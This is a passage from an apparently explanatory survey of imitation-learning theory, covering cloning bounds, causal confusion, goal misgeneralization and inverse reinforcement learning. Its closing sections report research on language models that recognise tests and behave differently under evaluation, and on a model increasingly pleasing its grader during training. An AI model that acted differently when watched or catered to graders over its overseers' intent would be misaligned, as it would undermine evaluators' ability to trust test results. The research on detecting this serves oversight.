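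A learner that can ask questions can work out the path one junction at a time instead of waiting for a lucky run. It asks repeatedly at the first junction, follows the majority answer, and does the same at the next. By a standard bound on majority votes, 54 answers at each of 40 junctions, or 2,160 in total, identify the entire path with a probability of at least 95%. For 80 junctions, the total is 4,800. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues asks fewer questions by asking only where its estimate is uncertain. Its guarantee is weaker if the favoured path passes through states where the demonstrator is nearly undecided.

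This example is consistent with the bounds for cloning, which compare the copy with the demonstrator as it actually behaves. The noisy demonstrator almost never reaches the better endpoint either, so matching its average reward is easy. The rule is identifiable, since every junction on the favoured path has some chance of appearing and unlimited demonstrations would reveal them all. But identifying it passively takes an impractical number of runs unless the horizon is short.

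### When the demonstrator is not on the list

A list of candidates often leaves out the demonstrator's exact policy. A small language model cannot reproduce every probability of a larger one, and a robot may lack information that its human demonstrator had. The list is then *misspecified*, and log loss can select a poor candidate even when the list contains a good one.

Suppose a demonstrator answers each prompt with one correct sequence of H symbols, and the learner has two candidates. Candidate A is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each correct symbol a probability of only 0.1. Candidate B is perfect except at one symbol in every sequence, which it gets right with probability 0.5. A gets about 1% of sequences wrong, and B gets half of them wrong. But A's average log loss per sequence is 0.01 × H × 2.3, while B's is 0.69 at any length. For sequences longer than 30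 symbols, B has the lower loss, so the learner selects B, and more data makes that choice more certain.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that this effect can be general. If the best candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, the candidate with the lowest log loss can be at a squared distance of order ε²H, capped at a constant. If some candidates give zero probability to things the demonstrator does, the result can be arbitrarily bad. A learner that fits each step separately cannot remove the factor of H by changing the loss. The proof of this last result uses an example in which the best candidate has an error of only 2^(−H), so it does not establish how severe the problem is for larger errors.

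The recorded runs do contain enough information to choose well. The ρ-estimator compares candidates on whole runs and limits how much any one run can count. In the example it selects A, because the 1% of prompts on which A fails cannot outweigh the rest. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the squared distance of the candidate it selects is always at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, plus an error that shrinks as 1/n. But the estimator is hard to compute, because for each candidate it has to find the other candidate that compares most favourably with it. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor nearly constant, even for a simple class of language models with fixed features.

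Even the ρ-estimator cannot find a better policy than the best one on the list. More runs bring the learner closer to what that policy can achieve, but only a wider list can reduce the error that remains.

### When no copy is ever exact

For continuous actions, the bound based on whole runs can fail even if the demonstrator is on the list, because copied actions are nearly always slightly off. If a steering angle cannot change abruptly from one position to the next, a learner can estimate it from n examples to within about 1/n. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that, in the worst case, no number of examples makes the estimate exactly right at new positions. Nearly every run then contains a mismatch, so a bound on the probability of a mismatch is useless.

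Whether these small errors matter depends on how the environment responds. In a simplified version of the paper's argument, x is a vehicle's distance from its intended line and u is the steering correction. At each step, the new distance is either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, and the learner does not know which. If the copy steers by u = kx, each step multiplies the distance by 1.05 + k in the first case and by −1.05 + k in the second. Setting k = −1.05 removes the error in the first case but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. For any k, at least one of the two factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more.

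Demonstrations that stay exactly on the line have x = 0 throughout, so they do not show which case is true or how the demonstrator would correct a deviation. A tiny initial error in the copy can then grow by at least 5% per step. At 5%, the error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and about 17,000-fold over 200. If the initial error shrinks as 1/n, every 14 additional steps double the runs needed to compensate.

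The full theorem covers systems that would settle down if the controls were left at zero. It applies to any learner that returns a smooth policy with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state, and the error grows until it reaches a fixed size. If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. A learner given the system's dynamics could avoid this problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

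The researchers also simulated one of these systems. As they trained a policy to imitate the demonstrator, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when run in the system rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than the learned policies because the system settled when nothing steered it systematically. For a similar reason, policies that chose several actions at a time and carried them out without observing the system in between avoided the exponential growth in error.

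Walker2d also has continuous actions and a deterministic demonstrator, yet its regret did not rise with the horizon. Exponential growth is therefore not inevitable, though the theory for exact matches cannot explain its absence there. Broader data can prevent it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that ordinary cloning of a smooth policy multiplies its error by at most an amount proportional to the horizon if the demonstrations are spread out around the usual route and the demonstrator reliably corrects deviations. Random disturbances to the demonstrator's controls can produce such data, because the recorded runs then include deviations from the route and the demonstrator's response to them.

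## Learning from correct answers when many answers are correct

The bounds in the previous section require a list of policies that includes the demonstrator's. Such a list is hard to write when a task has many acceptable outcomes. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct written solutions, which differ in method, wording and punctuation, and it is hard to predict how a particular student will choose among them. It is easier to say what makes a solution correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out how many demonstrations a learner needs if it can list the possible standards of correctness instead of the demonstrator's possible policies.

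Each training question comes with one correct answer, and the learner then has to answer new questions from the same source. Developers train language models this way in supervised fine-tuning. The whole answer counts as a single action, so the horizon is 1. In the simplest case, a *standard* is a reward function that gives an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The learner has a list of candidate standards, R, that includes the true one, but it does not find out whether its own answers were correct. It can earn full reward with any correct answer, even if the demonstrator would have chosen a different one.

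### Why a list of standards assumes less

Suppose the demonstrator always answers correctly and its policy is on a short list of policies. Replacing each policy with the standard that allows exactly the answers the policy might give produces an equally short list of standards. The standard made from the demonstrator's policy allows only correct answers. A method that works for short lists of standards therefore works for short lists of policies too.

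The reverse conversion fails because one standard of correctness can fit many policies. If a standard allows two answers to each of 100 questions, the demonstrator can, on each question, always give one answer, always give the other or toss a fair coin. These options alone make 3^100 policies, or about 5 × 10^47, and biased coins make the number infinite. The comparison depends on correct demonstrations, since the answers of a demonstrator that sometimes errs do not define a standard of correctness.

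### Two ways maximum likelihood can fail

Choosing the policy with the lowest log loss is also called *maximum likelihood*. To use it, a learner with a list of standards has to turn each standard into a policy. One natural choice is the policy that picks with equal probability among the answers the standard allows.

Joshi and colleagues give an example with one question and two standards in which maximum likelihood selects the wrong policy. In a small version, the true standard allows the answers A, E, F, G and H, and the false one allows A, B, C and D. The policy for each standard picks uniformly at random from the answers that standard allows. The demonstrator always gives A, which has probability 1/5 under the policy for the true standard and 1/4 under the policy for the false one, so maximum likelihood selects the policy for the false one. After 20 demonstrations the likelihoods differ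 by a factor of (5/4)^20, or about 87, and the factor grows with more demonstrations. The selected policy is right only when it picks A, which is 25% of the time. If the false standard allowed 100 answers and the true one 101, with only A in common, the selected policy would be right 1% of the time.

The learner could instead consider every policy whose answers are all allowed by at least one standard. This list includes the demonstrator, but it is so large that likelihood doesn't help the learner answer new questions. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1. One standard allows only 0 and the other allows both. After 100 demonstrations that all answer 0, a policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to the rest has the highest possible likelihood. If only 0 is correct, this policy is right on at most 1% of questions. A policy that always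 answers 0 is always right, but it has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer it.

Each example has an answer, A in one and 0 in the other, that is correct under every standard on the list. A learner that looked for such answers would need no demonstrations.

### A weighted vote among standards

When no answer satisfies every standard, the learner could discard the standards that the demonstrations contradict and give the answer that most of the remaining standards allow. This majority rule can make up to |R| − 1 mistakes, because the demonstration that follows a mistake may eliminate only one standard. Joshi and colleagues construct lists on which the rule makes nearly |R|/2 mistakes.

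Their own learner gives each standard a weight, which starts at 1, and goes through four steps for each question:

1. It adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of the standards that allow it, and gives the answer with the highest total.
2. It receives the demonstrator's answer.
3. It sets the weight of every standard that rules out the demonstrator's answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every standard that allows the demonstrator's answer but rules out its own.

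Suppose four standards have equal weights. Three of them allow answer B and two allow answer A, so the learner gives B. The demonstrator then gives A.

| Standard | Allows B (learner) | Allows A (demonstrator) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1 | 2 |

If standard 4 is the true one, B was a mistake, and standard 4 counts for more in the next vote. If standard 3 is the true one, B was correct and the doubling was unnecessary. The learner cannot tell which case it is in and does not need to know.

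The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the weight added in step 4 is at most the weight removed in step 3. The true standard always allows the demonstrator's answer, so its weight never falls, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. Therefore

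M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million standards the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it receives and in whatever order.

To answer new questions after training, the learner goes through its m demonstrations once and keeps a copy of the weights it had before each one. For each new question, it picks one of these m copies at random and gives the answer with the highest total. At most log₂|R| of its m training answers were wrong, and each was an answer to a question that had not yet influenced the weights. The expected error rate on a new question is therefore at most log₂|R|/m. An error rate of 5% takes 380 demonstrations for a million standards and 780 for a trillion. The 5% here is an average over training sets. For a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 5%, the constants in the theorem by Joshi and colleagues give about 7,700 demonstrations for a million standards. Neither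 bound depends on the number of correct answers per question.

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) use the same update for a program that sees strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. If the unknown language is on a list of N languages, the program makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. They also prove that for every N there is a list on which any program can be forced to make that many.

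### Good answers from an unknown policy

Matching the demonstrator's performance can be easy even when predicting its answers is not. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme example in which every question has two possible answers and both are correct, so any learner gets full marks without demonstrations. But the demonstrator has an arbitrary favourite answer to each question, and knowing its favourite for one question doesn't help predict the others. If 1,000 demonstrations are drawn from 2,000 equally common questions, at least half of the questions have no demonstration. A learner can only guess on those, so on average it fails to predict the demonstrator's answer to at least a quarter of all questions.

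More demonstrations would eventually reveal the favourites for any fixed set of 2,000 questions. But for any number of demonstrations, there is a larger set of questions for which that number is too few to reveal the favourites, even though no demonstrations are needed to answer correctly.

Demonstrations may also fail to reveal the standard of correctness. In the earlier example where the demonstrator always answers 0, even unlimited demonstrations would not show whether 1 is also correct. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar case with two languages that share a finite number of strings. As long as unused shared strings remain, the program can produce them without identifying the correct language. It risks a mistake only when they run out, and it makes at most one.

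### Two answers from an imperfect demonstrator

If the demonstrator sometimes errs, a single demonstration can no longer eliminate a standard. Joshi and colleagues handle this case with smaller changes to the weights. Let Δ be the difference between the best possible value and the demonstrator's. Their bound on the regret is then of order

√(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m.

For a fixed Δ above zero, the square-root term eventually dominates, as in the earlier bound for demonstrators whose random choices affect their reward. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that in the worst case no learner that gives one answer per question can avoid this. A learner that gives two answers and is scored on the better one needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, instead of 1/ε², to come within ε of the demonstrator's value. For ε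 = 0.01, that is 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the effect of the list's length.

They explain the difference with one question and two answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% when ε is 0.01. A learner that picks at random is right 50% of the time, but it has to reach 51%, so it must find out which answer the demonstrator favours. By the same calculation as for the cart's coin, this takes about 1,690 demonstrations for a 5% chance of error. A learner that returns both a and b scores 100% with no demonstrations, even though it can't tell which one is correct.

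With more questions and answers, two guesses may not cover every possibility, so the learner has to choose them well. In Chakraborty and Ma's method, the learner picks the answer that satisfies the standards with the most total weight, then adds the answer that does the same among the standards the first one fails to satisfy. After seeing the demonstration, the learner multiplies a standard's weight by 1.5 if only the demonstrator's answer satisfied it, and by 0.75 if only the learner's answers did. No weight reaches zero, so the demonstrator's mistakes can't eliminate the true standard.

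These factors work because the learner gives a second answer. It picks its answers so that the standards about to lose weight have at least twice the combined weight of those about to gain it, which again keeps the total from rising. Suppose the learner fails on one question where the demonstrator succeeds, and succeeds on another where the demonstrator fails. The true standard's weight then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. Each additional failure relative to the demonstrator raises it by at least another factor of 1.5, and the total weight limits how often this can happen. With a million standards, the learner can fail at most 34 more times than the demonstrator over any number of questions. For a single answer, the method's formula would give factors of 1.25 and 0.75. Their product is below 1, so the true standard could lose weight even while the learner did no better than the demonstrator,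 and the argument would fail.

For a million standards, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's bound is about 7,000 demonstrations with two answers and about 2,800 with ten. The bound by Joshi and colleagues for one answer is 23 million if the demonstrator is right half the time. Both are upper bounds with loose constants, so how they grow is more informative than the ratio between them. Halving ε doubles the bound for two answers and quadruples the bound for one.

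Programming tests often score the best of several answers (pass@k, for k answers), because running the code can show which attempt works. This is less realistic for an essay or medical advice, where someone still has to pick the best answer. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much of the advantage remains if that choice is unreliable. They also consider a stricter test, in which the learner has to match the demonstrator under every standard on the list at once. The number of demonstrations needed still grows on the order of 1/ε, but in some cases returning ten answers instead of two no longer reduces it.

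### What the list has to contain

All these guarantees assume that the true standard is on a known, finite list. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study the case where every demonstration is correct but no standard on the list matches the true one on every question. Even with three candidates, the gap between the learner's mistakes and those of the best candidate can grow in proportion to the number of questions. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of growth with only two. More demonstrations do not help here, because the learner can infer too little from a single correct answer about which other answers are correct.

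The weighted vote needs few demonstrations, but a direct implementation stores a weight for every standard. The number of standards grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe them, so even a finite list can be far too long to use. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the method to standards with continuous parameters. For scores that combine d known features linearly, the total shortfall stays below a constant multiple of d, no matter how many questions are asked. The general method still takes a lot of computation, although it runs quickly when a single parameter describes the standard.

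Dewasurendra tested such a case on film ratings from ten users. In each of 256 rounds per user, the learner chose from ten films and then saw which one the user had rated highest. A choice could fall short of the best available film by at most one point per round. Over all the rounds, the learner's choices fell short by a total of 3.5 points on average, compared with 14.8 for the demonstrated films. The learner thus did better than its demonstrator, but both were scored using a model fitted to the same ratings. The result shows that the method can handle noisy demonstrations, but not that it recommends better films.

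The guarantee for new questions covers only questions drawn from the training distribution. If two standards differ only on other questions, a learner cannot use the demonstrations to tell them apart, just as the cart's runs could not show its rule for the basement.

The learner also does not settle on one standard. Suppose three standards have equal weight, and each of three questions has an answer that two of them allow but none that all three allow. If a different pair agrees on each question, the learner's three answers break each standard once. Over a long series of questions, the learner can be correct nearly every time without following any single principle that it could report.

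## Runs that fit two rules equally well

The cart never goes to the basement, so its runs don't show which rule it would follow there. Runs can also leave a rule open in situations that the demonstrator meets all the time. If two features always occur together in the recordings, a rule based on one predicts the same actions as a rule based on the other. More runs recorded under the same conditions won't distinguish the two rules, because they won't contain one feature without the other.

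### A brake light and a pedestrian

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from camera images of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If we reduce each image to whether a pedestrian is present and whether the light is on, the recordings cover two of the four possible combinations.

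| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | In the recordings | Rule based on the pedestrian | Rule based on the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Yes | brake | brake |
| No | Off | Yes | drive on | drive on |
| Yes | Off | No | brake | drive on |
| No | On | No | drive on | brake |

Both rules fit every recorded image, as do the rules "brake if either feature is present" and "brake only if both are present." But a car that brakes only when the light is on can never start braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

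In the same illustration, another network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Without the light, it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well. The extra information made the first network worse because it added a wrong rule that fits the data. In the recordings, the human brakes for a pedestrian and the braking turns on the light. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates a pedestrian. Testing the network on held-back recordings does not expose the fault, because the same human produced them. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, though *causal confusion* is the more common name.

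Real recordings may separate the two rules slightly. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the light lags one image behind the pedal. In a minute of driving with a single stop, the rule based on the light is wrong in two images out of 600, once when the driver starts to brake and once when the driver lets go. Its error rate is only 0.3%, but a car following it would never stop. The two images are evidence against the rule, so the right rule is identifiable, but getting them right barely reduces the average error that a learner is trained to minimise.

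De Haan and colleagues tested for the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car climbing a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both networks predicted held-out actions with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network without the previous action approached the demonstrator's reward. The network with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did within the range tested. In Pong, it predicted held-out actions better than the other network but played worse.

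The tasks in which more demonstrations closed the gap resemble the case of the lagging light, where rare images distinguish the rules. For the other tasks, an experiment with limited data cannot show whether more demonstrations would have worked.

The previous action can cause trouble even when it isn't shown on a screen. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reproduces results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this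 as a widespread form of causal confusion. A network that receives past images can infer the previous action and repeat it, which is usually correct because drivers rarely change their actions from one moment to the next.

The paper's remedy works with only the existing demonstrations because the researchers assume in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature. The recordings don't contain that information, and the assumption would not help against a misleading feature that nobody had thought of.

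### Finding the cause by acting

If someone could switch the brake light on and off while a human drove, the human's indifference to it would settle the matter. De Haan and colleagues developed a method that gets similar evidence by letting the clone act:

1. It trains one network on the demonstrations while hiding random subsets of the features and telling the network which ones are hidden. The network thus learns a separate policy for every subset.
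2. It picks a subset, lets the corresponding policy act for one episode and records the total reward.
3. It estimates how much each feature adds to or takes away from the reward.
4. It favours the more promising subsets in later episodes, and finally returns the best one.

With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, far too many to try. The method therefore assumes that each feature has a separate effect on the score, which leaves only 30 effects to estimate. A policy that relies on the brake light can be detected at this stage because it drives badly, even though it matched the recordings.

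In MountainCar and Hopper, the method came close to the performance of a clone without the distracting feature after tens of episodes, and the researchers confirmed that it had selected the true causes. GAIL, a rival method that compares its own runs with the demonstrator's, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. The method then improved play in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a clone that used the same compression but had no distracting number. In Pong it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

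These results rely on a reward for each episode, which the demonstrations don't include. The researchers also tried replacing rewards with questions to the demonstrator about what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. This version improved on the confused clone in MountainCar and Hopper after a small number of questions, whereas DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. It didn't work in the Atari games, where the researchers suspect that agreeing with the demonstrator is too imperfect a substitute for reward.

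Both versions need features that correspond to separate things in the world. When the researchers mixed the features of MountainCar so that each number depended on all of them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with questions. Camera images mix features in a similar way. The researchers had not yet tested their remedy on realistic driving.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state, which an engineer can often control, and use the results to decide which features to hide from the clone. Their method needs neither rewards nor questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator. It may keep some misleading features, but varying the starting state reduces their number. They tested the method on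 two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a target, so the results give little indication of how it would work on a road.

### A coin that was always in the same place

The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In their version, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent trained on many different layouts, but in all of them "go to the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same place.

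When the researchers moved the coin to random positions, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal. No matter how many runs someone had recorded in ordinary levels, the agent would have looked like a skilful coin collector. The coin did have some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

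When the coin had a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. At 2%, the rare-behaviour formula gives a 95% chance of at least one such level among 149. One level is enough to rule out "go to the right" in principle, although a neural network needs more than one before its behaviour changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that an agent trained with coins at varying positions within only the rightmost fifth of the level could collect them anywhere.

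Results from a maze are less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though many of its training runs had the cheese elsewhere and so distinguished the two rules. Going towards the corner still worked well enough, and was apparently easier to learn.

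When the evidence leaves several rules open, which one the learner follows depends on its tendencies. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

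A new condition can also separate two explanations of the agent's failure. In CoinRun, the coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to the right. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The rate of any other behaviour in that test is therefore at most about 2.6%, with 95% confidence.

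Yet the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The critic and the part that chooses actions had thus learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Acting on information the learner cannot see

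Causal confusion comes from features that the learner would be better off without. A learner can also lack a feature that the demonstrator uses. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes drones that film highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers respond to.

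In the simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. Z stands for the speeds and positions, L for the tail light and X for the driver's action. The four cases below are equally common, and in each the driver takes the only action that earns a reward.

| Z (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Driver's action X (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver always earns 1, but in the footage X is 1 half the time whatever the value of Z, so the driver seems to choose at random. A copy that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns only 0.5 on average. So does any other policy that uses only Z, because the right action depends on whether Z and L match, and Z alone is not enough to tell. Unlimited footage would not change this. The earlier guarantees for cloning do not apply because they assume that the learner sees everything the demonstrator responds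 to.

Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when a learner can still be sure of matching the demonstrator's average reward. Their condition, the *π-backdoor criterion*, uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The learner first deletes the arrows that lead out of the action, which leaves only the connections between action and reward that the action does not cause. It then looks for a set of variables that it can observe before acting and that accounts for all of these connections. Once the learner knows the values of these variables, the demonstrator's action must give no further information about the reward in the altered diagram. If such a set exists, the learner can match the demonstrator by taking each action as often as the demonstrator did when the variables had the same values. If none exists, no policy is guaranteed to work for every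 system with that diagram.

The highway example fails the test because the tail light affects both what the driver does and which action is right. If drivers instead reacted to the light out of habit, and the reward depended only on their action, the speeds and the positions, Z would pass the test. The copy would act at random where the drivers were responding to the light, but this would not lower the average reward. The condition also holds, and ordinary cloning is justified, if the learner observes everything that directly influences the demonstrator's action and no hidden factor connects that action to anything else.

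The learner has to know the diagram to apply the criterion. As de Haan and colleagues note, passive observation alone is generally not enough to work out causes and effects, so this knowledge usually has to come from experiments or an understanding of the task.

Failing the test doesn't always rule out imitation, because the learner can sometimes use the recorded frequencies to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, the action affects an intermediate result, which affects the outcome, while a hidden factor influences both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. The demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time. If the recordings include the intermediate result and the outcome, the learner can calculate that always choosing action 0 would also succeed 82% of the time. The demonstrator also happens to choose action 0 82% of the time,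 but a learner that only matched this frequency would succeed about 70% of the time, because it would choose action 1 at the wrong moments.

Being able to predict an action's effect is also different from being able to match the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the learner can calculate the result of every available action, but none does as well as the demonstrator. In another case, the learner can be certain of matching the demonstrator's reward but cannot tell how high it is.

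### Choosing conditions that separate the candidates

If testers can list the rules they want to tell apart, they can work out which conditions they need before they collect data. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, did this for seven simple policies they had written. The policies answer logic questions, each of which presents some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

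One policy always answers correctly, and the others have known faults. For example, one keeps its original answer even when the facts change, another changes its answer after any edit, and another works only when certain letters stand for certain answers. To expose such faults, the researchers asked each question in its original form, with an edit that changed the right answer, and with a harmless edit that did not. They collected answers in two ways, by letting the model write its choice and by comparing the probabilities it gave to each option. They also assigned the letters A, B and C to the three answers in all six possible orders. This makes 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 conditions.

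| Conditions in the test | Number of conditions | Groups the test can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 1 | 1 |
| Plus an edit that changes the right answer | 2 | 2 |
| Plus a harmless edit | 3 | 3 |
| Plus the second way of collecting answers | 6 | 5 |
| Plus all six letter orders | 36 | 7 |

All seven policies give the same correct answer to the original question, so a perfect score on a million such questions could come from any of them. The researchers checked all 16 combinations of the four additions, and only the full set distinguished all seven policies. Leaving out any one addition made at least one faulty policy indistinguishable from the correct one.

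A tester who only wants to know whether a policy is the correct one needs much less, because two well-chosen conditions are enough to separate the correct policy from the other six. In one, an edit changes the right answer and the policy writes its choice. In the other, the edit is harmless and the tester compares probabilities. The letter orders also matter, but 26 pairs of this kind work. A single condition can expose several faults at once, so a short test can replace a long one if the testers know which faults to look for.

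Luo and colleagues also applied their test to two real language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small and released in 2024. The models answered 62% of the original questions correctly. They succeeded on all three versions in only 32% of cases, answering the original question correctly, following the edit that changed the answer and keeping their answer after the harmless edit.

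The guarantee holds only for the seven policies on the list. In these tests, the edits that changed the right answer replaced a fact, while the harmless ones added an unrelated fact. The two kinds of edit also differed in length and wording. A model that had learned to react to these surface differences could have passed without following the logic, because even the 36 conditions don't separate an edit's surface form from whether it changes the right answer.

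### When a model suspects a test

Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, and they want the results to hold in ordinary use. The results may not hold if a model can recognise a test. Suppose one model acts the same way everywhere, and a second acts like the first in tests but differently when it believes a situation is real. If both models suspect a test in nearly every recorded run, the recordings will look almost the same, and more runs will mainly give a more precise estimate of how each model acts when it suspects a test. The second model is not necessarily worse, since it might take more care in real use.

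The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This figure does not show that the model believed it was under evaluation or that it behaved differently as a result.

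The useful sample can shrink quickly. By the earlier formula, 1,000 clean test runs put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of misbehaviour. But if the model mentions that it may be in a test in 96% of them, only 40 runs remain, and the bound for those is 7.2%. Even that bound assumes that a model that doesn't mention a test doesn't suspect one. Testers usually learn about such suspicions from the model's written reasoning, so they will find it harder to sort the runs if that reasoning becomes less informative.

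Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and 5% to 23% of the real ones.

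How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Those that correctly took it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that took it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model which recognises a test behaves worse when it isn't being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats test awareness as a source of error in both directions.

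Counting how often a model suspects it is being tested is therefore not enough to correct the results. In one set of audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic's published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

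One remedy is to make test runs more like real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations, models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. But models that suspect a test equally often in both settings may still behave differently in them. OpenAI has also warned, according to Infobae, that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent or artificial details, so a setting that convinced one generation may not convince the next.

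Testers can also vary what a model believes, as OpenAI did to find out whether a model tries to please whatever system grades its work during training. Pleasing the grader and obeying other authorities usually require the same action, so the runs fit both rules. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward one programming style while European law requires another, and the other copy learned the reverse.

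The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often the model uses the first style. A model that favors that style regardless of the grader or the law uses it equally often in both, so the difference is zero. The difference is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the law. When the researchers applied the measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on.

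## Inferring the demonstrator's reward

OpenAI's researchers could tell whether their model followed the grader or the law because they had named both goals in advance and built a test to distinguish them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* usually starts without a short list of possible goals and tries to infer the reward a demonstrator is pursuing from their behaviour. With the right reward, a hospital could compute its cart's route through a new building, perhaps a better one than the demonstrator would have found.

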